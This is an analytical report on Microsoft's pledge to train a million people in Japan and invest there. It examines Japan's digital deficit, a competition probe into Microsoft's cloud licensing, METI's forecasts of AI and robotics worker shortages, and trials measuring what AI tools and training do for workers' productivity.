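The government and the central bank expected Japan's digital deficit for 2025 to exceed ¥6 trillion again. According to the Nippon.com article *Japan's Digital Deficit Raises Sovereignty Concerns*, Japan now earns more than ¥4 trillion a year from digital exports, including anime royalties, but pays foreign providers more than ¥10 trillion. Those payments include Azure fees and Windows licences.

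These are large amounts even for Japan. In the fiscal year to March 2026, its deficit on all goods and services was about ¥2.5 trillion, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Balance of Payments for 2025 F.Y. (Preliminary)* (2026). Without the digital deficit, it would probably have had a surplus. But Japan can afford its cloud bills, because income from its investments abroad gave it an overall current account surplus of ¥29.26 trillion in 2024.

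The one-million pledge would add fairly little to the deficit. Even if every trainee led to $10,000 of new spending over four years, and all of that money left Japan, the deficit would grow by about ¥400 billion a year, or 6% of the 2024 figure. Some of the money would stay in Japan, because Microsoft has to pay Japanese builders, electricity companies and staff. If a customer used Sakura's GPUs through Azure, Sakura would presumably keep part of the fee. Sakura would have spent much of that on Nvidia's chips, but those count as imported goods, not digital services.

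Some economists also doubt that the digital deficit is worth worrying about. *Gains from Digital Services Imports in Japan*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls the concerns "overstated" and argues that imported digital services make Japanese firms and exporters more competitive. That is plausible, since a car maker that designs parts faster with foreign software may earn more from the cars than it pays for the software. But this argument addresses only the complaint about money. A customer who gets good value from a service can still be in trouble if the supplier raises the price or stops providing it.

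### The competition inquiry

Japan's competition authority, the Japan Fair Trade Commission, suspects that Microsoft has been making it harder for customers to choose another cloud. It inspected Microsoft Japan's offices on 25 February 2026, five weeks before Smith's visit. Jiji Press' *Microsoft Japan Raided for Alleged Biz Obstruction* reports three suspicions, citing informed sources: that the company told customers they would have problems if they used clouds other than Azure, made Microsoft 365 unavailable on some of those clouds, and charged more for it on others.

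The commission confirmed the investigation on 4 March and asked other businesses for information, as MLex's *Japan watchdog calls for input on Microsoft cloud, software practices* (2026) reported. It is examining the licence terms of Windows, Windows Server, SQL Server, Microsoft 365 and Visual Studio, according to GRC Report's *Japan Opens Antitrust Investigation Into Microsoft Over Cloud Licensing Practices*. The commission stressed that it had not decided whether Microsoft broke the law.

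Licence terms can change which cloud is cheaper. In an invented example, a retailer can rent servers from Google for ¥1 million a year or similar ones on Microsoft's Azure for ¥1.1 million. If the retailer's software needs Windows Server, and the licence costs ¥200,000 more on Google's cloud than on Azure, then Azure is cheaper overall. The retailer would choose Azure because of the price of Microsoft's other software, and Google could do little except cut its own price further.

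Training would add to the pressure from licensing, because the retailer would have a second reason to stay with Azure if its engineers knew it better than Google's cloud. The licensing is more troubling, since Google can offer free courses of its own but can't change what Microsoft charges for Windows Server. If the commission finds that Microsoft broke the law and makes it change its licensing terms, the training would be much less worrying, because engineers who know Azure would be working for employers who are freer to leave it.

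*Microsoft Japan probed over alleged anti-trust violation* (Arab News, 2026) reported that Microsoft told AFP it was "fully cooperating" with the commission. The head of its Japanese unit also said the company was complying (PYMNTS, 2026), but neither statement included a defence of the licence terms.

Britain, like Japan, is examining Microsoft's business software. Its competition authority is deciding whether Microsoft has enough power in that market to need special rules, and its work includes research on how easily customers could switch to alternatives (CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026)).

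Microsoft probably didn't announce the $10 billion mainly to improve its standing after the inspection, though the timing might suggest it. A company can't plan spending of that size in the five weeks between the two events, and the training for Denki Rengo had begun the previous October. The commission had also raised concerns about the cloud market in a 2022 report, according to MLex's *Japan Microsoft probe follows cloud concerns identified in 2022 JFTC report*, so Microsoft had reason to want goodwill in Tokyo long before the inspection.

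### Does keeping data in Japan give Japan control over them?

Microsoft responds to worries about dependence by saying that customers can have its technology "on Japan's terms", because they can keep their data in the country and use GPUs run by Japanese companies. Takaichi accepted at least part of this argument. Whether she was right depends on which risk worries the customer.

Data residency deals with the danger that data will leave Japan. The Hiroshima robot maker can promise its customers that their videos will stay in the country.

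Demands from a foreign government are harder to guard against. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data are in another country. An ordinary Azure data centre in Tokyo gives no protection from this. Sakura's GPUs might give some, because Microsoft can't hand over a video it can't access. But if Azure's management software can open the storage that holds the video, it may make little difference that a Japanese company owns the disks. Microsoft and Sakura would have to publish the technical design before anyone could tell whether it can.

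Encryption could protect data more than their location does. A computer normally has to decrypt data to process them, so whoever runs the machine might be able to read them. Confidential computing decrypts the data only inside a protected area that the operator can't look into. In June 2026 Sakura and a partner, Acompany, reported that they had run an AI model this way on Nvidia GPUs in a Japanese data centre, which they called a first for Japan (Cloud Watch's *さくらインターネットとAcompany、ソブリンAIの実現に向け国内データセンターのGPU環境を利用したAI処理の検証に成功* (2026)).

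If the Azure service worked like that and the customer kept the keys, neither Sakura nor Microsoft could read the robot maker's video, so neither could give it to anyone. The customer would still have to trust Intel and Nvidia, the American companies whose chips provide the protection. The test also ran on Sakura's own cloud and covered running a finished model, not training one.

Keeping data in Japan does not help users if the service stops. On 13 November 2026, a large Microsoft outage left Japanese government employees unable to open Outlook and other Microsoft products, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Hit by Microsoft Massive Outage* (2026). Staff used paper instead. Deputy Chief Cabinet Secretary Masanao Ozaki told reporters that Microsoft was working on the problem and that the government was watching closely, though there was little else the government could do.

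A Japanese cloud can also fail, so the outage is a better argument for having a second supplier than for having a Japanese one. Microsoft's Azure Local, which runs Azure software on the customer's machines, partly addresses the risk of outages. Since February 2026, customers have been able to use it without any connection to the public cloud. A ministry could use it to keep an essential system running during an outage, but would need its own hardware and people who know how to maintain it.

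| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | Whose cloud software | If Azure goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's data centres in Japan | Microsoft | Microsoft | Work may stop |
| Sakura's or SoftBank's GPUs through Azure (planned) | Sakura or SoftBank | Microsoft | Unclear, because customers manage the work through Azure |
| Azure Local, disconnected | The customer | Microsoft | Work continues |
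| SoftBank's cloud with Sarashina | SoftBank | Oracle | Work continues |

The data can stay in Japan in all four cases, so location alone is a poor test of control. Because all four use American software, SoftBank's Oracle-based cloud makes a customer less dependent on Microsoft but no less dependent on the United States.

The Japanese government spreads its work among suppliers. Microsoft's March 2025 update lists METI and the Digital Agency among the users of its AI services, and the Digital Agency has approved Sakura's cloud for government systems in fiscal 2026. This is a reasonable way to limit the risk of depending on one supplier, but it requires engineers who can work with more than one cloud, and the one-million pledge will train people only on Microsoft's.

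### The Japanese model as an alternative

Noetra, the consortium led by SoftBank, will develop the domestic AI model that the government is funding. The government also wants 10 million AI-equipped robots working in more than a dozen sectors by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

Chen reported first-year public funding of ¥387.3 billion for Noetra, nearly as much as the ¥400 billion a year that Microsoft's package averages. If Noetra receives the full ¥1 trillion, the later payments will average only about ¥150 billion a year. Microsoft's money will mostly buy computers that can run many different models, whereas the government's is for developing one family of models.

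The Japanese model can therefore replace only part of what Microsoft sells. A hospital using it will still need servers, storage and a way to control who sees what. It could rent these from Sakura or SoftBank, or run the model on Azure if Noetra allows that. Microsoft has good reason to want the hospital to choose Azure, and it named the development of Japanese language models as one of the main uses for its partners' GPUs.

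SoftBank leads the work on a model meant to reduce reliance on American AI, but it has also agreed to help train a million people to use Microsoft's. It probably expects to earn money whichever one its customers prefer. For the Japanese model to be widely adopted, engineers will have to learn to build with it, and the largest training programme SoftBank has joined so far doesn't list it as a subject.

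## The forecast shortage of AI and robotics workers

Microsoft justified its training with METI's forecast that Japan will be short of 3.26 million AI and robotics workers by 2040, but METI already had a newer figure of 3.39 million. *Japan estimates over 3.3m unfilled jobs requiring AI, robotics skills in 2040* (Kwaak, 2026) reported the new figure on 28 January, and METI finalised it on 5 March, four weeks before Smith's visit. The difference between the two figures hardly matters, but METI published the new one with a breakdown by industry that fits the pledge poorly.

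### How METI calculates the shortage

METI bases its forecast on the economy it hopes Japan will have in 2040, not on today's vacancies. The first version, *「2040年に向けたシナリオ」の定量化と2040年の就業構造推計について* (2025), assumes that domestic investment grows by 4% a year to ¥200 trillion, a target shared by government and business, and that the economy grows by 3.1% a year, or 1.7% after inflation. To estimate the demand for each occupation, METI works out how many people each industry would need in that economy, then divides them into occupations using the 2020 mix of jobs, adjusted for work that machines will take over.

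METI estimates supply from a forecast of how many people will be working in 2040, assuming that recent trends in each industry and occupation continue. The shortage is demand minus supply.

Suppose an industry has 100 engineers and 300 clerks. In METI's growth scenario, it needs 250 engineers and 200 clerks in 2040, because it needs more engineers to look after the new robots and software. If past trends continue, it will have 150 engineers and 300 clerks. METI would then report a shortage of 100 engineers and a surplus of 100 clerks, even though the industry would have the 450 workers it needs in total.

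METI's revised national forecast, *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）について* (2026), projects that employment will fall from 67 million people in 2022 to 63 million in 2040. METI expects no large shortage overall, because AI, robots and better-trained workers will make up for about two million people. It forecasts surpluses of 4.37 million office workers and about 1.6 million professional and technical staff outside the AI and robotics category, but a shortage of 2.6 million people in factories, construction and services.

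METI's tables give shortages only for its growth scenario. *2040年の産業構造・就業構造推計について*, which Muto (2025) submitted as METI's minister, puts the 2040 economy at ¥975 trillion in that scenario and ¥607 trillion if investment stays as flat as it has been for 30 years. Companies in the smaller economy would presumably need fewer engineers.

The forecast also doesn't account for how people would respond to the shortage. If engineers became that scarce, their pay would rise, more students would choose engineering, and some companies would drop projects they couldn't staff. METI reasonably describes the shortage as a risk if current trends continue, and the forecast shouldn't be read as a prediction that 3.39 million jobs will go unfilled.

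### Who counts as an AI and robotics worker

METI's AI and robotics category combines occupations "such as" mechanical engineers and information-processing engineers, though its slides don't give the full list. Kwaak attributed the unfilled jobs to "a dearth of AI and/or robotics literacy", as the category's name might suggest, but METI didn't measure literacy, so its forecast doesn't establish that cause. If Kwaak's explanation were right, a large training programme would be the obvious answer.

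Kumamoto Prefecture's examples for the official job classification list designers of tools, moulds and industrial plants as mechanical engineers. The category of AI and robotics workers therefore includes mould designers who have never used AI, but excludes accountants who have used it to automate much of their department's work.

*2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026), a June presentation by METI, notes that the ministry has forecast occupations but still needs to show which skills employers will want. METI is drawing up a list of about 1,300 skills, which it hopes to link to courses and job advertisements. Once the list exists, an outsider could check whether a course on Microsoft Foundry teaches a skill that manufacturers lack.

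METI's 2019 study of IT workers covered a group much closer to what most people would call AI workers. It counted people in business who research AI models, develop AI software, or plan and sell products that use AI. It forecast a shortage of 124,000 of them in 2030 if the AI market grew by 16.1% a year, and 12,000 if it grew by 10.3%. Those numbers predate ChatGPT and are surely out of date, but they give an idea of how much of the 3.26 million is due to its broader category.

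### The revision of March 2026

| AI and robotics workers | First version, June 2025 | Revision, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed at the start | 1.96 million (2021) | 2.36 million (2022) |
| Demand in 2040 | 4.98 million | 7.82 million |
| Supply in 2040 | 1.72 million | 4.43 million |
| Shortage in 2040 | 3.26 million | 3.39 million |

METI raised its demand forecast by 2.84 million workers and its supply forecast by 2.71 million, so the projected shortage grew by only 130,000. Revising supply alone would have cut the shortage to 550,000, while revising demand alone would have raised it to 6.1 million. The similarity of the old and new totals is therefore not evidence that the forecast is reliable.

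METI first forecast that the supply of AI and robotics workers would shrink by an eighth by 2040. Nine months later, it expected the supply to nearly double. The ministry says it improved its method by adding regional trends, looking more closely at how AI affects each occupation, and splitting education into finer groups. It also seems to have counted somewhat different people, since the starting workforce grew by 400,000 between 2021 and 2022, far too many for one year's hiring.

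If METI's revised forecast of demand is right, one in eight workers in Japan will need to be in this category in 2040, compared with one in 28 in 2022. METI gives no margin of error for either version of the forecast.

### Which industries are short

METI's revised table marks shortages with a minus sign and surpluses with a plus sign. The national totals confirm this, because office workers have a plus and AI and robotics workers have a minus.

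| Industry | AI and robotics workers in 2040 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 1.25 million too few |
| Wholesale and retail | 770,000 too few |
| Construction | 260,000 too few |
| Transport and postal services | 260,000 too few |
| Hotels and restaurants | 210,000 too few |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 70,000 too few |
| Information and communications | 1.02 million too many |
| All other industries (by subtraction) | 1.59 million too few |

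Information and communications, which covers software companies, systems integrators and telecommunications firms, is the only industry where METI forecasts a surplus of AI and robotics workers, of one million. Most of the five partner companies work mainly in this industry, so Microsoft will train engineers mainly through it.

METI doesn't explain the surplus, but it may result from the forecasting method. The supply forecast extends recent growth in IT employment to 2040, while the demand forecast comes from a separate model of the economy. IT companies may just have been hiring faster than the growth scenario requires, in which case they would slow down long before they had a million more engineers than they needed. If that is a reason to doubt the surplus, it is equally a reason to doubt the shortages, since METI calculated both in the same way.

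### Would the training reduce the shortage?

If a programmer at Fujitsu takes an Azure course, the forecast shortage stays the same, because METI already counts her as part of the supply. The course would reduce the shortage only if it brought someone into one of the occupations METI counts, or kept someone there who would otherwise have left.

The pledge is for engineers and developers, so most of the trainees are probably AI and robotics workers already. If one in ten were new to the field, the pledge would add 100,000 people, or 3% of the shortage. Some of them would retire before 2040, ten years after the programme is due to finish.

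METI's figures suggest training a different group, humanities graduates in office jobs. Japan would have 1.63 million more of them than it needs, and 1.35 million too few humanities graduates in AI and robotics occupations. METI evidently expects many of these engineers to come from outside the sciences. Retraining a shipping clerk as a junior systems engineer would reduce both the surplus and the shortage by one. But this would take months of teaching per person, and Microsoft has announced no such programme under the one-million pledge.

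Training can also make existing engineers more productive, so that a company needs fewer of them. METI's growth scenario already includes the effect of reskilling "to a certain extent", so the forecast shortage of 3.39 million is what remains after some successful training. If companies trained nobody, the shortage could be larger. That is a decent argument for the pledge, but it means that some of the training is needed just to keep the shortage from exceeding the forecast.

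Microsoft can reasonably answer the complaint about industries by pointing out that METI's table classifies people by employer, and that Japanese manufacturers get much of their software from IT companies. According to Mizuho Bank (2025), IT companies employed 73.6% of Japan's IT workers in 2020, compared with 35.1% in the United States in 2021. An integrator's engineer who spent three years on a food factory's control system would still be counted under information and communications, though the manufacturer would benefit if she learned to do that job better.

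This reply is largely right about software. Muto's paper says that manufacturers will employ more information-processing engineers as they sell more digital services with their goods, so integrators can supply some of the skills that manufacturing lacks. But an integrator can't easily supply a mould designer, and METI doesn't say how many of the missing 1.25 million are mechanical engineers. The reply also doesn't address the national shortage. METI has already subtracted the IT industry's surplus to get 3.39 million, so Japan would still be short of that many workers even if every spare engineer moved to a factory or a shop.

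A second reply is that skills matter within an occupation. A factory may have plenty of engineers but too few who can build an AI inspection system. METI agrees that it needs to look at skills, and this is the best case for training people who are already engineers, though it doesn't depend on the 3.26 million figure. A more modest statistic suits the courses better. In the same passage as the forecast, Microsoft cited its own survey, in which 67% of Japanese executives felt pressure to improve productivity.

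### The 790,000 missing IT workers

Discussions of Japan's engineers also often cite a forecast shortage of IT workers. NTT DATA's *Developing Next-Generation IT Human Resources* cites research that predicts a shortage of "up to 790,000 IT workers in 2030". 中财网's *Devin-kun”爆火日本 AI填补工程师巨大缺口* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, gives 789,000 and dates the official forecast to 2023. But METI published the figure in 2016 and reached nearly the same number using a different method in 2019.

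In 2019, METI estimated that Japan had needed 1.25 million IT workers the year before and had 1.03 million. To forecast demand, it assumed that the number of workers needed would rise in proportion to the IT market and fall in proportion to productivity gains. In the scenario with the fastest growth, the market is 67% larger in 2030 and each worker produces about 9% more, so demand is 1.25 million times 1.67, divided by 1.09, or about 1.92 million people. METI expected a supply of 1.13 million, which left a shortage of 787,000.

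METI's contractor, the research firm Mizuho Information & Research Institute, set out the alternatives in the full report, みずほ情報総研's *平成30年度我が国におけるデータ駆動型社会に係る基盤整備（IT人材等育成支援のための調査分析事業）* (2019).

| Productivity growth a year | IT market grows about 1% a year | About 2.7% | About 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 164,000 too few | 449,000 too few | 787,000 too few |
| 2.4% | 72,000 too many | 161,000 too few | 438,000 too few |

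The widely quoted figure is the largest of METI's six estimates of the shortage. It assumes a growth rate in demand taken from a survey in which Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency asked 6,000 companies how much their need for IT workers would grow, and 2,173 replied. Companies may well overestimate their own growth. METI based its lowest growth rate on market forecasts and economic growth, and set the middle rate halfway between the other two. NTT Data quotes the figure with the words "up to", which many people omit.

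The 2016 forecast put demand at 1.65 million workers and supply at 860,000. By 2019 METI had raised both by 270,000, so the shortage stayed at about 790,000. METI later made large changes to supply and demand in its 2040 forecast too, and the shortage again barely changed. Nothing suggests METI intended this either time, but people who remember only the shortage figure will think the forecasts are steadier than they are.

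The 790,000 and 3.26 million figures also cover different groups of workers. The 2019 study included system designers, programmers and other IT engineers, but not mechanical engineers. Adding the two figures together, or treating the first as a step toward the second, would therefore be a mistake.

### How AI that writes software changes the demand

METI made its 2019 forecast before AI could write useful programs. The city of Sapporo has since used Devin, a coding agent from the American company Cognition, to update more than a million lines of old code. The city expected the job to take 200 engineer-months, but it took about a quarter of that time, 中财网 reported. The report reads like publicity for Cognition, and updating old code suits an AI agent particularly well, but old systems are also a large part of what Japanese integrators are paid to maintain.

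If a job needs a quarter of the labour it used to, customers have to order four times as much work to keep the same number of engineers busy. They will order some more, because a city that couldn't afford to replace its old systems at 200 engineer-months may manage it at 50, but a fourfold increase is much less certain.

As a rough guide, the 2019 model implies that removing the shortage of 787,000 workers would require productivity to grow by 5.23% a year from 2018 to 2030, or 84% in total. If it grew by only 0.7% a year until 2026, engineers would have to become about 74% more productive in the remaining four years. Such a gain would have seemed implausible in 2019, but Sapporo's engineers far exceeded it on one project. Engineers also spend time in meetings, on testing and with customers, though, where the savings are smaller.

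There are signs in Japan that junior work is suffering first. A senior researcher at the Mitsubishi Research Institute told Recruit's magazine *College Management* (2026) that programmers were already starting to become unnecessary in the IT industry. His institute estimates that generative AI could do 9 of a systems analyst's 23 tasks, and that those 9 take up half of the analyst's working time. The share is 6% for an IT project manager, because much of the job involves dealing with people. These estimates cover what AI could do and are based on American job descriptions, so they don't show that anyone has lost a job.

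*Background and prop artists, assistant programmers cited as game industry jobs* (Amber V, 2026) lists assistant programmers among the video game workers AI has affected most, and reports the firm Hiraku Agent's suggestion that demand for basic tasks may be falling. *AI Reshapes Japan's Job Market* (News On Japan) cites a Kyodo survey in which 25 of 111 leading companies planned to hire fewer new graduates for fiscal 2027. The survey is weaker evidence about engineers because it covers graduates of all kinds and companies cut hiring for many reasons.

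Experienced engineers may be in a better position. *AI時代の技術者、価値は「書く量」から「判断」へ IPAが海外の研究を整理* (Akinai, 2026) reports that the Information-technology Promotion Agency reviewed foreign research and concluded that an engineer's value depends less on how much code they write and more on dividing a customer's requirements into pieces that AI can handle, checking the results and fitting them together. In October 2026 ITmedia asked firms that supply engineers to other companies whether AI would make their business unnecessary. It reported that the kind of engineer clients want had clearly changed, though these firms have a commercial interest in saying that clients still need engineers.

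The partner companies are adjusting too. 茶山 (2026) reported in *〈巨人の戦い方〉AIで激変の｢グローバルIT市場｣でNTTデータGが見いだす勝機…破壊される既存モデルにどう向き合うか* that NTT Data's group wants to invest more in businesses that bring in recurring revenue, because it can't go on working in IT as it did in the past. A company that relies less on selling engineers' time has less need to employ as many engineers as it can find.

Forecasts for the whole labour market differ widely. Matsuoka and Hayakawa (2026) of the Nomura Research Institute expect Japan to be short of about 11 million workers in 2040. The Mitsubishi Research Institute forecast in 2023 that the country would lack 1.9 million in 2035, but it now expects a surplus in 2040 after including AI agents and robots in its estimate. In the 2050 forecast in *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか* (Hoshino, 2026), a study for the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, the surplus in IT and office jobs grows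 as software AI spreads, while care homes and building sites remain short of people.

### METI's scenario for faster AI

In its revised forecast, METI considers what would happen if generative AI and robots advanced faster than it assumed. Demand for office workers in 2040 would be 6.8 million instead of 10.4 million, while demand for AI and robotics workers "may increase further". METI gives no number for that increase.

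Fukao (2025), in *AI・ロボット技術の進展と2040年産業構造の推計*, describes the economic model behind the forecast. To estimate which jobs machines could do, he and his colleagues asked leading scientists and engineers in autumn 2024 what level AI and robots would reach by 2030 and 2040 in 53 skills, abilities and other features of work. They received 13 usable answers and compared those levels with what each occupation requires. If AI is well above the required level in a skill, that part of the job counts as automatable, and skills that the job needs at a high level carry more weight. For example, a job that needs level 5 in calculation and level 3 in negotiation would score about 5/8, or 0.63, if AI could do only the calculation.

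System consultants and designers scored 0.096 for 2024, compared with 0.132 for mechanical engineers and 0.520 for general office clerks. Only university teachers and researchers scored lower. The 2024 score for system consultants and designers now looks too low, given what coding agents can do, though the experts expected it to reach 0.414 by 2030 and 0.772 by 2040.

The model also assumes that companies adopt a technology eight years after it becomes cost-effective for a firm of 500 people, so a tool that reaches that point in 2026 has no effect in the model until 2034. Eight years may be about right for robots in small factories, but many Japanese companies have adopted AI assistants much faster.

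Both assumptions probably make METI's forecast underestimate how quickly software work will be automated, but faster automation doesn't necessarily reduce the demand for engineers in the model. Fukao assumes that AI needs people to run it, so that ¥38 of every ¥100 a company spends on doing a task with AI goes on labour, compared with ¥62 when people do the task themselves. He calls the split provisional because he had hardly any data to base it on. METI doesn't show how it gets from this model to 7.82 million workers, but the assumption would help to explain why it expects greater use of AI to increase the demand for engineers.

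Demand for these workers therefore depends largely on how many people it takes to keep AI systems working. If a factory needs an engineer for every few robots, METI could be right that demand will rise. If one engineer can supervise agents that do the work of a whole department, ¥38 is far too much. Demand may also vary within METI's category, with more work for people who install robots and less for those who write routine code. Fukao concludes that it is still unclear which AI specialists Japan will need.

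## Studies of what training in AI tools achieves

In a November 2025 survey of Americans, a sizeable share of workers thought AI training was important, but many employers did not yet provide it. Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw (2026) analysed the survey for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access*.

Researchers have much less evidence about what the training achieves, because most trials compare people who have an AI tool with people who don't. If a company gave 100 engineers GitHub Copilot and a course, and they then wrote more code than 100 colleagues who got neither, nobody could tell whether the course made any difference. To find out, researchers have to give everyone the same tool and train only some of them.

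### Ten minutes of training for law students

Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, ran a trial with 164 law students, who took an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. One group had no AI, a second could use a language model, and a third could use it after about ten minutes of training.

The training raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%. Students with both access to the model and training scored 0.27 grade points, or about a third of a letter grade, higher than students with access alone. Students with access alone scored no higher than students without AI, and they wrote shorter answers.

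Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that the training worked mainly by getting more students to use the model, though the margins of error are wide. But if the whole gain of 0.27 grade points came from the extra 15 students in every 100 who used the model, each of them would have had to gain about 1.8 grade points, or nearly two letter grades. More likely, the training also helped some students who would have used the model anyway, or the true gain is smaller than 0.27.

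The trial's results are still encouraging for short courses. An engineer who avoids Copilot because she doesn't trust it might start using it after one online lesson. But a course can't have that effect on someone who already uses Copilot every day, so the benefit should shrink as AI assistants become normal at work.

Brief advice doesn't always help, either. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial by Franco and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, in which 572 students had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and then practised for about 20 minutes. Some could only browse the web, some had ChatGPT, and some had ChatGPT with written advice on using it to learn. In an exam without AI, neither ChatGPT group did detectably better than the web-only group. The law students could use AI during their exam, so both results may be right. A few minutes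 of instruction may help people do better work with AI without helping them learn the subject.

### Two ways to teach Copilot at Gap

Microsoft's own researchers tested two kinds of Copilot training on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026, *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*). One group took a standard course on Copilot's features and how to write a prompt. The other learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", rather like a smart intern, and to refine its answers over several rounds. Both groups then used Copilot to write a response to worries about Gap's use of AI, such as privacy and job losses.

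An AI model graded the documents out of 20. The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 and the standard group 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than two thirds of the documents got full marks, which left little room for a better course to raise the average. After seeing this, the researchers instead compared the share of documents with full marks, which was 77% in the thought-partner group and 62% in the standard group.

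However, those percentages exclude people who handed in nothing, who made up 55% of the thought-partner group and 37% of the standard group. Each group started with 194 people. A perfect document came from 67 people in the thought-partner group and 76 in the standard group, so the advantage disappears when everyone is included.

The thought-partner group also worked under harder conditions. Its session was in the afternoon, just after an exercise in which pairs had to discuss a plan over Teams and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. Many pairs couldn't connect, and 26 of the 97 produced nothing, compared with 4 of the 97 pairs who had worked however they liked in the morning. The afternoon pairs' finished plans averaged 10.7 out of 22, against 15.6 for the morning pairs. Farach and colleagues calculate that this gap is about three times the largest effect that time of day usually has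 on performance.

The trial can't show whether Copilot training works, because everyone in it received the training. It is better evidence against making people follow a fixed procedure for using AI, at least when the procedure depends on a video call.

A much larger trial, registered as *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026), could give a clearer answer. The researchers plan to divide about 10,000 employees into four equal groups, which will receive training, emails encouraging them to use AI, both, or neither. They will measure whether employees start using AI, whether they continue, and how well they use it. No results appear to be public yet.

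### GitHub Copilot at three companies

Studies of programmers are larger, but they mostly measure the effect of the tool rather than of training. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company chose at random which developers got GitHub Copilot first. The researchers found that developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (proposals to add code to a project) a week.

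This figure is an estimate for the people who used Copilot, and the average for everyone offered it would be lower. Suppose a company offers Copilot to 100 developers, 40 of them use it, and the group's output rises by 10%. If the other 60 worked as before and everyone started at the same level, the 40 users must have produced an average of 25% more.

The estimate is also imprecise because output varies a great deal from week to week. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. The published version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* notes that the results differed between companies.

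Only Accenture offered its developers training, an online call that explained how to install and use Copilot and its advantages and disadvantages. Microsoft just emailed invitations, and 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. After two reminders in February 2023, that rose to 42.5%, though ChatGPT had come out in the meantime and probably made people more curious. Comparing the companies can't show what the training added, because Accenture also asked managers to encourage their teams, and its 320 developers worked in different offices on different projects.

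The Copilot of 2022 and 2023 mostly completed code that a developer was already typing, so the 26% figure is a poor guide to what an engineer in Japan would gain from a coding agent in 2027.

### Experienced developers who worked more slowly

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems and is unconnected to METI, got the opposite result. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

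One task was to fix a program that splits text into sentences. It treated the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and the developer finished in 24 minutes.

Across all the tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

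Lack of training alone probably doesn't explain why the developers were slow. METR gave them live training in Cursor, the AI code editor most of them used, and checked that they could edit their own code with it. Those who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Becker and colleagues found better support for other explanations. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, the projects averaged more than a million lines, and the AI was unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

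Participants were free not to use AI even when it was allowed. They lost time because they misjudged when it would help, and a good course might teach that judgment.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) re-analysed METR's data and also found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, but showed that with only 16 developers, the margin of error depends heavily on the method. METR's range is 2% to 39% longer, while a more cautious calculation gives a range from very slightly faster to 42% longer. Each task was done only once, either with AI or without it, so the share of tasks that AI sped up could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

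### Newer tools

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had been in the earlier trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Either result could be due to chance.

METR (2026) considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and the true gain was probably larger. In its February 2026 progress report, METR concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, unlike those of early 2025, so the 19% slowdown no longer describes current AI coding tools.

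The developers' mistaken belief that they had sped up is still a reason to be cautious about self-reported gains in speed. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers had been in 2025. If engineers said at the end of a course that they now worked faster, that would be weak evidence that the course had helped.

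Microsoft has since studied coding agents among tens of thousands of its own engineers. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers GitHub Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, which engineers control by typing commands. The researchers predicted from the output of colleagues who never used either tool how many pull requests engineers using one in the second week of January 2026 would have completed without it. The users completed 24% more than predicted, and the gain didn't clearly fade over four months.

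The study wasn't a randomised trial, so keen early users may have differed from their colleagues in ways the model didn't account for. The researchers repeated the calculation with a false start date in October 2025 and found no gain, which makes such differences a less likely explanation. They also disclose that Microsoft sells these tools and encourages its staff to use them.

The study found that engineers were much more likely to try Copilot CLI if people around them already used it. The odds that an engineer would try it were about three times as high where more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager used it as where none did. If an engineer's own manager used it, the odds were 82% higher. Influence probably doesn't explain all of this, since similar people tend to work together. But the findings suggest that a company such as Fujitsu would get more from training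 a whole team and its manager together than from training the same number of people scattered across the company.

Some trials may understate what AI tools can do because participants have few colleagues to learn from. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025) describes an experiment in which Microsoft and 66 large firms gave half of 7,137 workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The median worker had just one close colleague with access, whereas workers at a company that gave Copilot to everybody would have more people to learn from.

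### Why the results differ

| Study | AI tools from | Measure | Change with AI | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 2022–2023 | Pull requests | 26% more | 6% to 46% more |
| Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 | Time per task | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| METR, returning developers | Late 2025 | Time per task | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| METR, new developers | Late 2025 | Time per task | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |
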